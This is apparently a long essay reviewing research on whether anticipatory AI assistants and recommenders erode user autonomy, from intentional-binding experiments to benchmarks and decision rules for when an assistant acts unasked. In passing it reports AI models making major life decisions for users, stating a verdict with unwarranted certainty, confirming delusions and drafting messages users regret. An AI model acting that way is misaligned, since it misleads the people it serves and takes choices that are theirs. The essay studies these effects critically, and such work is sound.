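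### A gap that feels shorter

When people press a button and hear a beep a moment later, they tend to perceive the press as later than it was and the beep as earlier. The neuroscientist Patrick Haggard called this shrinking of the gap "intentional binding". When magnetic stimulation of the brain made people's fingers move, Haggard and colleagues found that the gap felt longer instead. Many researchers therefore treat binding as a measure of agency. With it, they don't have to ask people how much control they felt, a question people may answer with whatever seems reasonable.

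One way to measure binding is to have people estimate the gap:

error = estimated gap − actual gap

A lower error means that the gap felt shorter, which researchers take as a sign of greater agency.

Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, used this method with 24 people, who moved a mouse from the centre of a screen to whichever of two targets they chose. The computer pulled the cursor towards the nearer target and was extremely unlikely to help them towards the one they hadn't chosen. Hitting a target caused a beep after a short delay.

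| Help | What the computer did | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | −16.8 ms |
| Mild | Pulled weakly while the person moved the mouse | −16.3 ms |
| Medium | Pulled more strongly while the person moved the mouse | +9.9 ms |
| High | Took the cursor to the target once the person had started | +4.5 ms |

Measured agency dropped when help increased from mild to medium. Coyle and colleagues had expected a gradual decline, and they suggest there may be a tipping point below which a computer can help without weakening the sense of agency. Participants' comments indicated that they noticed even the mild help, so it doesn't seem to have left their sense of agency intact only because it went unnoticed.

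The computer almost always guessed the target correctly, so on this measure an accurate guess about what someone wants does not by itself protect their sense of agency. But the evidence for a tipping point is thin. The overall difference between the four levels was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). Oddly, measured agency also did not fall again at the highest level, where people lost the most control because the cursor kept going even if they stopped moving the mouse.

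### Pressing the last button

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) automated a task one step at a time. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise supervised a simulated aircraft. When another plane blocked the route, someone had to choose a new heading, set it with a wheel and press a button to carry it out. At first, the participant did all three steps. Then the computer chose the heading, then it also set the heading, and finally it did all three steps while the participant watched.

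With each step that the computer took over, participants felt a longer gap between the command and its result, and gave lower ratings of how much they had caused the manoeuvre. The lower ratings are unsurprising, since participants were doing less. The time estimates are more interesting because participants pressed the same button at three of the four levels, yet the gap after the press felt longer when the computer had already chosen the heading. Choosing and planning therefore seem to contribute to the feeling of having caused something, along with the final movement. This fits the account in which people feel autonomous when their own thoughts seem to cause what happens.

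An assistant that proposes a complete booking and waits for a yes leaves the man in roughly the position of someone who only presses the last button. He keeps his authority but hasn't made the choice himself. If the result carries over to dinner, asking permission would preserve only part of the feeling that the booking was his own. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* also describes an experiment in which people felt the most agency when they had the most alternatives and the least when they had only one. So three suggested restaurants might feel more like his choice than the single right one, even if he picked the same place, though he would then have to decide among them.

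The experiment was small, and its most extreme level, where participants only watched, is hard to compare with the others. Those participants had no button press to judge the gap from, so they judged it from a light and a sound.

### What does binding measure?

Other researchers doubt that binding has much to do with agency. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to compare people who pressed a button with people who watched a virtual hand press it. The perceived time gap shrank equally in both cases. The researchers concluded that people perceive events as closer together when one seems to cause the other, whoever is responsible.

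Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, couldn't reproduce this. In their first experiment, with 26 people, the gap felt like 271 milliseconds on average when people pressed the button themselves and 335 when they watched a virtual hand press it. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, found that the gap felt no shorter after a voluntary movement than after a passive one, though it felt shorter after either than after an event that involved no movement by the participant. The virtual-reality study *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* found no binding at any of the delays it tested.

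*Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (Tanaka, 2024) offers an explanation that could fit some of this. Tanaka fitted twelve mathematical models to 76 people's time estimates. In the models that generally fitted best, people combine what they perceive with expectations about how likely it is that the press caused the beep and how soon a beep should follow if it did. The estimates suggest that people expect their actions to have immediate effects, so they remember the two events as closer together. If so, binding depends on agency only to the extent that acting oneself strengthens the belief that one event caused the other.

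Another experiment by Coyle and colleagues raises a similar doubt. The gap shrank by 109 milliseconds when people caused a beep by tapping their own arm, and by 43 milliseconds when they pressed a key. The researchers infer that people feel more agency when they tap their skin. But people caused the beep just as surely when they pressed the key, and tapping their arm also gave them an extra sensation to connect with the beep.

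The evidence from the cursor experiment is therefore weaker than it first appears, because it relies only on binding. The flight experiment provides stronger evidence, because participants' ratings fell along with binding.

### A more accurate system

Most of these experiments don't vary accuracy, but Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) did in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*. They analysed results from 34 people who watched a cloud of moving dots and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. In some rounds people chose the key themselves, and in others they had to press the key the computer chose and marked. They made the computer less accurate than the participants, about as accurate, or more accurate.

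Binding was weakest with the most accurate system, but only when the system displayed how confident it was. This is usually interpreted to mean that accuracy reduced people's sense of agency. Yet people liked the most accurate system far more, giving it an average satisfaction score of 74, compared with 39 for the least accurate one.

This could be the trade-off that critics of anticipation fear, in which people are happier with a better system but feel less responsible for what happens, but binding may not be a good measure of agency here. When the system didn't display its confidence, binding was stronger in rounds where people had to obey than in rounds where they chose freely, and a good measure of agency shouldn't give that result. Vantrepotte and colleagues suggest that binding reflects how much mental effort people invest in a task, and people probably do pay closer attention to a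 system that often gets things wrong. The best system also didn't predict what people wanted. Each round had a right answer, and the system outperformed people at finding it.

### Help that makes people feel more in control

Help can also strengthen people's sense of control. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had 17 students steer a moving dot into a square with two keys. In half the rounds, the computer secretly ignored many of the commands that would have turned the dot away from the square. Students rated their control higher in these rounds than in rounds where the computer carried out every command, even though they actually had less.

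This happened only when the dot responded 0.4 or 0.7 seconds late, which made it hard to steer. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the help made no clear difference to performance or felt control. Wen and colleagues explain that when people can't easily tell which key press did what, they judge their control by how well the task is going. The help may not need to be secret, since a later experiment found a similar increase among people who knew about it.

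Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, raised this kind of help in steps. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. Without telling them, the computer reduced their errors by a fixed share, a:

visible error = (1 − a) × actual error

With 90 percent help from the computer, a cursor that would have been 100 pixels off target appeared only 10 pixels off. People felt more in control with 33 percent help than with none. With 66 to 90 percent help, their ratings did not differ clearly from those without help. At 95 and 100 percent, they felt less in control, although they thought they were performing better than ever. They did not feel clearly more in control with perfect automatic tracking than when the computer made their errors two thirds worse.

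Ueda and colleagues conclude that a small contribution may be enough to maintain people's sense of agency. That is true of their task, but the 90 percent figure measures how much of the error was removed, not how many of the decisions were made. Participants had to keep moving the joystick, and the researchers set the same goal for all of them.

The drop probably happens because people compare the movement they expect with the movement they see. When the cursor follows the bar perfectly while their hand lags behind, the mismatch becomes too obvious to ignore. A computer that predicted exactly what the person was about to do, including their mistakes, would produce no such mismatch. Nobody in these experiments built one, but this explanation suggests that people may notice an assistant that improves on their choices sooner than one that copies them.

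The results for the sluggish dot suggest that help adds most to felt control when people's own actions don't reliably achieve what they intend. Assistive robots are the extreme case. Suppose a woman who can't move her arms gets a robot arm that feeds her. The robot does nearly all of the movement, but if she decides what to eat next and when, she controls more of the meal than she did when a carer held the fork. Comparing her with someone who eats unaided would miss this gain. She might still object if the robot predicted when she wanted the next bite, because timing is one of the few things she still controls.

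People may also accept more help if they set its terms beforehand. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) asked 66 people to solve sliding-block puzzles with an AI that could make moves for them. In one version, people pressed a button for help. In the other, they chose before each puzzle how long they had to be idle before the AI stepped in and how many moves it would make. Performance was similar, but people viewed the AI more positively in the second version, where it acted without a new request but only on conditions they had chosen, and they could stop it at any time. However, viewing the AI more positively doesn't necessarily mean they felt more in control.

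### Whose story is it?

When people write, they care about ownership as well as control. A novelist who freely accepts every sentence an assistant suggests has been in charge throughout, but may not feel that the book is theirs.

*Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of unrequested suggestions. The results come from only 15 writers, because the other 15 participants played the AI, choosing and editing suggestions from a language model. Each writer spent 45 minutes outlining each of two stories. For one story, they received ready-made next sentences, which they could add with a click. For the other, they received questions and ideas about the plot, which they couldn't insert directly.

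Writers reported more autonomy and a stronger sense of ownership when the AI offered questions than when it offered ready-made sentences. With questions, they also thought the AI had contributed less, and they found the work more mentally demanding and rushed. Both kinds of suggestion arrived unasked and left the decision to the writer, so those features don't explain the difference, but the ready-made sentences supplied more of the text.

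Across all the sessions, writers who thought the AI had contributed more tended to feel less autonomous. But in some sessions they reported high autonomy and a large contribution from the AI. Yin and colleagues think that the AI had inspired these writers instead of writing for them, and they define a measure of this:

inspiration = creativity gain ÷ AI contribution

Creativity gain measures how much the writer's new words differ from the earlier text, and AI contribution measures how closely the writing after a suggestion resembles that suggestion. Writers tended to report both autonomy and help in sessions that scored highly on the formula combining the two. The idea is plausible, and one writer described elaborating on details that the AI had suggested, but the formula is a poor test of it. A writer who ignored the AI and changed the subject would also score highly, because the text would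 contain many new words and resemble the suggestion very little.

Yin and colleagues didn't vary how well the sentences matched what writers had in mind. Once writers have read a good next sentence, they can't find out whether they would have thought of it, so they may doubt that it is theirs even if they were seconds away from writing it. A better sentence wouldn't necessarily help either. Yin and colleagues cite earlier work in which people sometimes wanted to include their own ideas even when the AI could offer better ones.

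But one of the 15 writers felt more in control with the ready-made sentences, perhaps because accepting or rejecting a sentence is easier than answering a question. Ownership presumably matters less when the text is only a means to an end. For example, few people would mind if Codex predicted their request to run the tests again.

### From a cursor to a holiday

The numbers from these experiments don't carry over to larger choices. Wen and Imamizu's review *The sense of agency in perception, behaviour and human–machine interactions* (2022) describes the sense of agency as a by-product of human movement. Someone steering a cursor can compare what their hand did with what they see a moment later, but someone who books a holiday in January and travels in July can't make that comparison. Nor would anyone expect the six months to feel shorter to people who made the booking themselves.

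The kind of help also differs. In the cursor experiment, people picked a target and the computer helped them reach it. The equivalent for a holiday is an assistant that fills in the forms after a couple have decided on Crete, not one that picks Crete for them. The flight experiment comes closer to the assistant that picks Crete, because the computer took over a decision, but the pilot already had a clear goal, which was to avoid a collision. People planning a holiday often have to work out what they want, and doing so may be what makes the trip feel like their own.

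Two findings could plausibly carry over to assistants because they don't depend on fast movements. People felt they had caused less when the computer made the decision and they only pressed the last button. And when it was hard to tell who had done what, they judged their control by how well things went. A couple who had discussed islands with an assistant for weeks might therefore feel that they had found Crete themselves if they enjoyed the holiday, and be quicker to remember that the assistant suggested it if they didn't.

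## Can autonomy shrink without anyone feeling it?

If a couple can come to believe that they found Crete themselves, their feelings don't reliably show who chose it. Their autonomy could therefore shrink while their sense of it stays the same or grows. Someone might enjoy every accurate suggestion an assistant makes and still lose practice in choosing, room to change, or influence over what they come to want.

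### The former smoker

A woman quits smoking in March after fifteen years. Her assistant has learned from years of her orders, and every Friday it puts cigarettes on the shopping list it proposes. Most weeks she deletes them. After a bad day in May she leaves them on the list, and the assistant records a correct prediction, which makes it more likely to suggest cigarettes again.

A recovering smoker's wish not to want cigarettes is a metapreference, and it barely appears in her purchase data because when she acts on it, she buys no cigarettes. André and colleagues point out that a system trained on past purchases would keep reminding her of her habit, which might make a relapse more likely.

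Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, applies the same argument to social media. Suppose a man stops at a video for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it or hated it, or he may have looked up because his wife was talking to him. The recommender registers the same twelve seconds in each case. Brown quotes a simplified version of the formula that platforms use to rank posts, in which P is a probability:

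value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

The last three terms penalise bad content, so platforms don't pursue engagement alone. But no term represents what the user would like to want.

The best evidence of a gap between what people do and what they want on reflection comes from an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), which Brown describes. Participants could set limits on their own screen time that were hard to override. Although nobody paid them to, 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept using those limits into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. Few people would have had a reason to set such limits if their phone use had matched what they wanted on reflection.

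The experiment doesn't show that recommenders created the gap, since people smoked and overate before recommenders existed. It also concerned phones and social media, where systems learn mostly from clicks and pauses, but the former smoker can tell her assistant that she has quit. Whether the assistant gives that statement more weight than fifteen years of orders depends on how the company built it.

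Metapreferences can mislead too. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (2024) contrasts what people choose with what they would choose given adequate information, better options and enough self-control. Nobody can directly observe what people would choose under those conditions. A man who watches television every night and says he wishes he read more may mean it, or he may be saying what sounds respectable. An assistant that took him at his word could fill his evenings with novels he doesn't enjoy.

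### People who become easier to predict

Suppose the man with the Friday table would eat at the Vietnamese restaurant six Fridays in ten if left alone, and elsewhere on the other four. An assistant that always suggests the Vietnamese restaurant is right 60 percent of the time. If its suggestions lead him to go there eight Fridays in ten, it is right 80 percent of the time without having learned anything about him. He now eats elsewhere half as often, so he is less likely to find somewhere he would like better. In the next round of training data, he appears even keener on Vietnamese food.

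Autonomy can shrink without anyone intending it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) cites computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a recommender can predict people better if it makes them more predictable.

Most of the evidence that recommendations narrow what people consume comes from simulations. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models people who choose partly from their own preferences and partly from recommendations, with a recommender that is regularly retrained on their choices. The variety of what each simulated person consumed fell over time with every recommender and every dataset. How often the simulated people followed recommendations mainly affected how varied their consumption was at the start, and had little effect on the decline.

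The result is consistent, but the simulated people followed recommendations at a fixed rate. Real people can get bored, and someone who has eaten pho for eight Fridays in a row may start ignoring the assistant. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes several similar simulations, some of which start from real records of film ratings or Amazon purchases. There seems to be no study that follows real people for years, some with a recommender and some without.

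Other studies have found that recommenders *increase* the variety of what each person consumes while making people more alike. This can happen when a recommender shows everyone the same few popular things that they would not have found alone. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) therefore measures the two effects separately, using the average genre of what a person consumes and how widely their consumption varies around that average. The variation matters more for one person's autonomy. If a woman's taste in films becomes broader and more like her neighbours', the culture may become duller, but she has more to choose from than before.

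Even a real decline in variety can be harmless. A man who has tried forty restaurants and settled on one has narrowed his habits by learning what he likes. He has lost something only if he no longer comes across things that would make him want to change.

Predictive text provides some evidence from real people, though only over short periods. *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) reports that two people writing reviews with suggested phrases independently wrote "the acting was top-notch". Another was writing "warm and funny", noticed the suggestion "heartwarming" and decided it was better. That writer could reasonably say that the suggestion helped them express a thought they already had.

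*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) cites earlier research in which people who wrote with suggestions produced shorter and more predictable texts. More predictable writing is easier to suggest, so the same loop could occur here. The paper's own finding, stated in its title, is more troubling because it concerns what people think and not just how they phrase it. But neither study can show whether someone who has used predictive text for ten years writes or thinks differently once it is switched off.

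### Finding out what one wants

People often don't know what they prefer until they have to decide. Someone comparing two flats may discover, while trying to justify the larger one, that they care more about a short walk to work than about space. If an assistant picks the larger flat before they start comparing, they never learn this. They also can't tell the assistant, so its next suggestion will be based on the same incomplete information.

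André and colleagues describe a study in which American voters believed that a policy's content should matter more than which party supports it, but the party influenced their votes more. When researchers asked them to reflect on this belief, they gave the content more weight. An algorithm trained on their earlier votes would have recommended the party line. The study is good evidence that reflection can change a choice, although some voters may just have wanted to look consistent after stating a principle.

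Skipping decisions might also make people worse at deciding. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved arithmetic and reading problems with or without AI help. Those who had help and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than those who never had it. Choosing a flat differs from these problems because it has no right answer. The finding about giving up may be more relevant, since comparing flats is also tedious and easy to abandon, but the study didn't test people who were trying to work out what they wanted.

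Predictions can also prompt people to think about themselves. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. The recommendations raised a question she might not otherwise have asked, though they didn't settle it for her.

Whether autonomy can shrink unnoticed depends partly on whether people understand why a system shows them what it does. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who gets posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must behave like a conservative and distances herself from her family. In fact, the system showed her the posts because of where she lives, so she has thought hard about herself on the basis of a mistake.

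### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Anthropic and academic researchers, is the first large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with an AI assistant. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Losing a skill isn't enough to meet this definition. People who use GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars are no less able to live by their values.

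Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly counted conversations with the *potential* to disempower. For example, the assistant might confirm a delusion (beliefs), decide for the user who was right in a quarrel (values), or write every message to a partner, which the user then sends unchanged (actions). One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

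The sample was 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe type, found in about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 percent). Severe potential to distort values and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 percent of those about software.

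Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.018 percent of conversations, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a message the assistant drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". This figure is probably too low because it leaves out people who regretted a message but never told the assistant.

The study is only indirectly about anticipation. Users typically asked for the scripts and verdicts, often repeatedly, whereas an assistant that anticipates wishes provides them unasked. Confirming a delusion also has little to do with predicting what someone wants. But the study does show that some people will hand over very personal decisions when that is easy, and an assistant that offers first would make it easier.

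### Why approval is a poor measure

Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower got a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, values or actions. The share was well below average when users had apparently acted against their values, but still above average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs.

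This pattern suggests why approval is a poor guide. A man who asks for the perfect message to his ex-girlfriend can rate it as soon as he reads it, but he won't know until later whether he regrets sending it. If he does, he may rate the conversation badly. Someone whose beliefs have become less accurate doesn't feel that regret, because the mistaken belief makes the conversation seem helpful. A person who has stopped seeing anything new won't give an assistant a lower rating for things they never saw.

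Only some users give ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a less directive answer. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer, in which case the ratings would reflect what they want. Training on approval won't necessarily make disempowering answers more common, either. When the researchers used one of Anthropic's models of human preferences to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the rate of disempowering answers didn't change much.

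People's reports of their own agency have the same weakness. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, who consistently linked their use to gains in agency. Many of them may be right, since a chatbot can help someone write a complaint or plan a career change they would otherwise have put off. But people who felt that AI was weakening them had probably stopped using it daily, which would have excluded them from the study. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) found that people who customised their AI companions also reported more autonomy, but warns that this could be "pseudo-autonomy" because the study measured no objective change.

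### Scoring the assistant instead of the user

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants behave in ways that should support people's agency, defined as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately by taking action. It covers six kinds of behaviour. For each, a language model wrote 3,000 possible user messages, and the researchers used automated methods to select 500 good and varied ones. The assistant answers each message once. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scores each answer, starting from ten points and deducting some for each listed fault. In one test, a statistics student asks for guidance without the direct explanation, and an assistant that gives the final answer anyway loses seven points.

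| Behaviour | What the assistant should do | Average score of 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for crucial information the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respect an odd value, such as caring more about palindromes than money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false claim in the message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
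| Encourage learning | Help the user to work out the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become, say, the user's boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at respecting unusual values, averaging 25.1 percent. On important decisions, companies' averages ranged from 59.5 percent for Anthropic to 17.8 percent for xAI. A typical answer expressed some hesitation and then recommended what to do. Newer models weren't reliably better. Several asked clarifying questions far more often than their predecessors, but Claude models' scores on social boundaries fell from around 90 percent to between 12 and 24 percent within a generation.

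The scores depend on contestable ideas about what supports agency. When 468 people rated a sample of the answers, they disagreed considerably with one another, and o3 agreed with their average better than individual people did. Scoring the first behaviour also comes close to assuming that anticipation reduces agency, because an assistant that correctly guesses the missing information loses points for not asking, even if the user gets exactly what they wanted. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer an assistant that guesses, and they advise developers not to treat the scores as targets.

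*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) adapted these criteria and tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. A simulated user tried to provoke failures in conversations of up to six turns. On the adapted criteria, models showed the desirable behaviour in 72.7 percent of tests but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 45.8 percent. The scoring is too different to show whether models have improved since 2025. Agency and learning were among the weakest areas in the full benchmark, which covers much more than agency.

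In one conversation, the simulated user asked Terra to help weigh a secure but dull job against an offer in another city. Terra first asked questions and suggested a way to compare the two. The user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, and Terra said, "Turn down this offer." Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count this as a failure because Terra made the choice for the user. But a good friend might also give in when pressed for an opinion, and the user could still accept the offer. Terra's more serious fault was sounding far more certain than it had reason to be, which it conceded when the user challenged it.

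Neither benchmark measures effects on users. An assistant could score badly without making its users any less capable, and one that asks all the right questions could have a user who has stopped thinking about the answers.

### Haven't other people always shaped our tastes?

People read what their friends recommend and choose careers partly because a relative thought they would be good at them. Brown calls us "recommended selves" for this reason. He imagines a mother who asks her son, an aspiring oncologist, how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. Her question influences what he wants and probably helps him understand himself better. So an assistant doesn't reduce people's autonomy merely by influencing their tastes, because nobody's tastes are free of influence.

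This reply answers anyone who thinks autonomy requires preferences that no one else has influenced, but it is less reassuring about the three mechanisms. The mother knows what her son hopes to become, and she can explain her question. She is also one of several people who influence him, so if her advice is bad, a friend or teacher may correct it. One assistant could influence what a person eats, reads and buys, and whom they reply to first, and overlook the same thing each time.

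A second reply is that accurate anticipation frees attention for choices that matter more. A woman who no longer has to think about detergent has a little more time to decide whether to change jobs. This is plausible and is much of what makes delegation worthwhile, but it depends on people handing over the small decisions and keeping the large ones. Anthropic's study gives some reason to doubt that they do, since the highest rates of potential disempowerment were in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Those cases were a small minority, though, and none of these studies recorded what people did with the time they saved.

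### A study that could settle it

Researchers have already run experiments with some of the necessary parts. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 625 ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked access, and the researchers surveyed participants again two weeks after the experiment ended. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 adults to use one of three styles of AI for 12 sessions or to use none.

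Longer studies are harder, partly because the people who answer a follow-up may not represent the original group. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed 114 participants a year after a five-week experiment that had found no measurable rise in self-reported dependency. All of them had agreed to be contacted again, and people who worry about their AI use may be either more or less willing than others to answer such a survey.

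Researchers could test whether anticipation reduces actual autonomy by giving new users the same assistant for a year and randomly assigning whether it waits to be asked, offers help or acts on its own. They could also make its predictions less accurate for some users, to separate the effect of accuracy from that of initiative. Then they would switch the assistant off for several weeks and see how people chose without it.

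Researchers could measure an effect of each mechanism. They would have participants write down at the start which habits they wanted to change, then check whether they had changed them. During the weeks without the assistant, the researchers would record how often people tried something new. They would also give people unfamiliar options and record whether they picked ones they later liked and how soon they stopped comparing. Asking how free people felt would still be useful, because a hidden loss would make the groups differ in what they did but not in how free they felt.

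The researchers would have to record people's metapreferences before anyone used the assistant. If they asked only at the end, a man who had given up wanting to read more would look like someone whose assistant had served him perfectly.

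## How should an assistant decide whether to wait, offer or act?

Nobody has run that year-long study, but companies already have to decide what their assistants do unasked. Many recent proposals build on a rule from the 1990s, under which an assistant should act only if it expects acting to help the user more than doing nothing would. The rule could include the benefit people get from choosing for themselves, but recent versions have no separate term for it.

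### A calendar that opens itself

The rule comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999), which describes a Microsoft Research program called LookOut. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated how likely they were to want to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it waited, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

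To choose between acting and doing nothing, the program has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let B be the benefit of opening the calendar for a user who wants it, and H the harm of opening it for one who doesn't. If p is the probability that the user wants it, acting is better when:

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H ÷ (B + H)

If opening a wanted calendar saves the user 3 units of trouble and opening an unwanted one causes 1, LookOut should open the calendar whenever the probability that the user wants it is above 25 percent. If the user is absorbed in something else and an unwanted calendar would cause 6 units of trouble, that probability has to be above 67 percent.

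Asking a question usually annoys people less than an unwanted action, but helps them less than a wanted one. So the program should wait when p, the probability that the user wants the action, is below a lower threshold, act when it is above a higher one, and ask when it is in between. Horvitz let users either set both thresholds or rate how good or bad they found each outcome and have the program calculate the thresholds.

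More recent papers keep this structure. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) applies it to programming agents, which can notify a developer, ask a question, draft something or stay silent. *PASK* (2026) describes an assistant with long-term memory whose objective is the value of its help minus a penalty for unnecessary or badly timed interventions.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the fullest list of the drawbacks of proactive help. It adds the immediate benefit to any long-term benefit the user would endorse, then subtracts the drawbacks of interrupting, asking, making mistakes and intruding on privacy. The list omits the loss of a choice the user would have liked to make. A designer who thought of this loss could count it as a lost long-term benefit.

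### Adding the value of choosing

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show what difference the value of choosing makes. An assistant has predicted that the man will want his usual table and can either book it or offer to. Answering an offer costs him a. If the assistant books without asking and is wrong, putting that right costs him C. Booking without asking also costs him V, the value of the choice he didn't get to make, and he loses that whether or not the prediction was right. The benefit of a correct booking is the same in both cases, so it drops out. Acting beats offering only if:

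a > (1 − p) × C + V

Here p is the chance that the prediction is right. Suppose an offer costs 1 and a wrong booking costs 20:

| Value of choosing, V | What it means | Accuracy needed before acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | He doesn't care who chooses | Above 95% |
| 0.5 | He would slightly rather choose | Above 97.5% |
| 1 or more | Losing the choice is at least as bad as answering a question | Acting is never better |
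| −1 | Choosing is a burden to him | Above 90% |

Better prediction reduces only the harm from mistakes. Once V is as large as the inconvenience of being asked, the assistant should ask even if it is never wrong. The guitarist in the smart home seems to have been in this position. But for someone who finds choosing a burden, an assistant that is wrong almost one time in ten can still be worth having.

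V includes only the value of choosing that an offer would have preserved, and the flight experiment suggests that pressing the last button preserves only part of the feeling of having chosen. Suppose the man values choosing a restaurant at 2, and an offer of one ready-made booking preserves 40 percent of that. V is then 0.8, and the assistant should act only if its accuracy is above 99 percent. If the offer preserves nothing, because he presses yes without reading it, V falls to zero and 95 percent is enough. A poor offer can therefore make acting look better than it is, and the remedy is to improve the offer.

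An offer can also do harm beyond the time it takes to answer. Harari and Amir found that offering help threatened people's self-image about as much as acting did. A harm that is the same in both cases doesn't affect the choice between offering and acting, but it is a reason to wait. If a correct booking would save the man 5 units of trouble and an offer causes him 1, the assistant should offer only when p is above 20 percent. If the offer also hurts his pride by 1 unit, p has to be above 40 percent.

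The cost of a wrong booking depends a lot on whether he notices it. Suppose he notices four times out of five and cancels, which costs him 5. The other time, he fails to turn up and pays a fee, which costs him 80, so the average is 20. A message that he is sure to see would reduce this to 5, but he has to read it. If we value the attention this takes at 0.5, the assistant needs to be only 90 percent accurate to act when V is zero, but should never act when V is 0.5 or more. An assistant should tell people what it has done, but this means that acting for them saves less attention than it seems to, because reading about a booking takes nearly as much as approving one.

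The rule also treats every Friday as a separate decision. The assistant could ask once whether he would like the table every Friday until he says otherwise. If asking has a burden of 1, that is 0.02 per Friday over fifty Fridays. V probably falls too, since he has chosen the arrangement. For repeated tasks, asking once and then acting will often be better than asking every time or never asking.

### Permission isn't a cost

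If V is small and the prediction is good, the rule allows an assistant to act without permission. Tang and colleagues think this is a mistake, because if permission were just another term in the sum, a large enough expected benefit could outweigh the lack of it. They make permission a condition instead. The assistant keeps a record of what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when, and may choose only among actions that the record allows. Only a verified event, such as the user giving or withdrawing consent, can change the record. The assistant can't change it by guessing from the user's behaviour that they would probably agree, but it may ask them.

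This is what separates the secretary who books a table from the neighbour who does.

Tang and colleagues treat severe risks similarly. They rule out an action if its chance of serious harm exceeds a fixed limit, however good the average result. An assistant that tidies someone's inbox might save a few minutes every day but have a small chance of deleting the only copy of a contract. The minutes saved could easily outweigh that risk on average, but few people would want an assistant to take it for them.

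### What is one choice worth to one person?

A company can use its records to estimate, at least roughly, how accurate an assistant is and how much harm its mistakes do. V, the value of choosing, is harder to estimate. Experiments don't give a usable average because V is positive for some people and negative for others, so an assistant would have to estimate it for each person and task.

High stakes are a good reason to ask, mainly because mistakes do more harm. They are a less reliable sign that people value making the choice themselves. People in motivation studies benefited a lot from making trivial choices, and the bereaved French parents seem to have coped better because doctors made the most important decision for them.

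Reversibility also helps mostly with mistakes. If the man can cancel the table with one tap, C is small, but being able to undo the booking does little for someone who wanted to make the choice himself.

A better guide is probably how closely a choice relates to a person's identity. An assistant could start by assuming that V is high for presents, clothes and messages to friends, and low for detergent and printer cables. It would sometimes be wrong, so people would need an easy way to correct it.

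The best evidence is what people say they want, provided the question is specific. Asking whether they value their independence may reveal little, as the German lottery experiment suggested. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule, "Always ask before purchases over $50". A rule like this is much more useful because it doesn't require the user to know, or the assistant to guess, how much the user values choosing in general.

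### Why accepted suggestions don't reveal it

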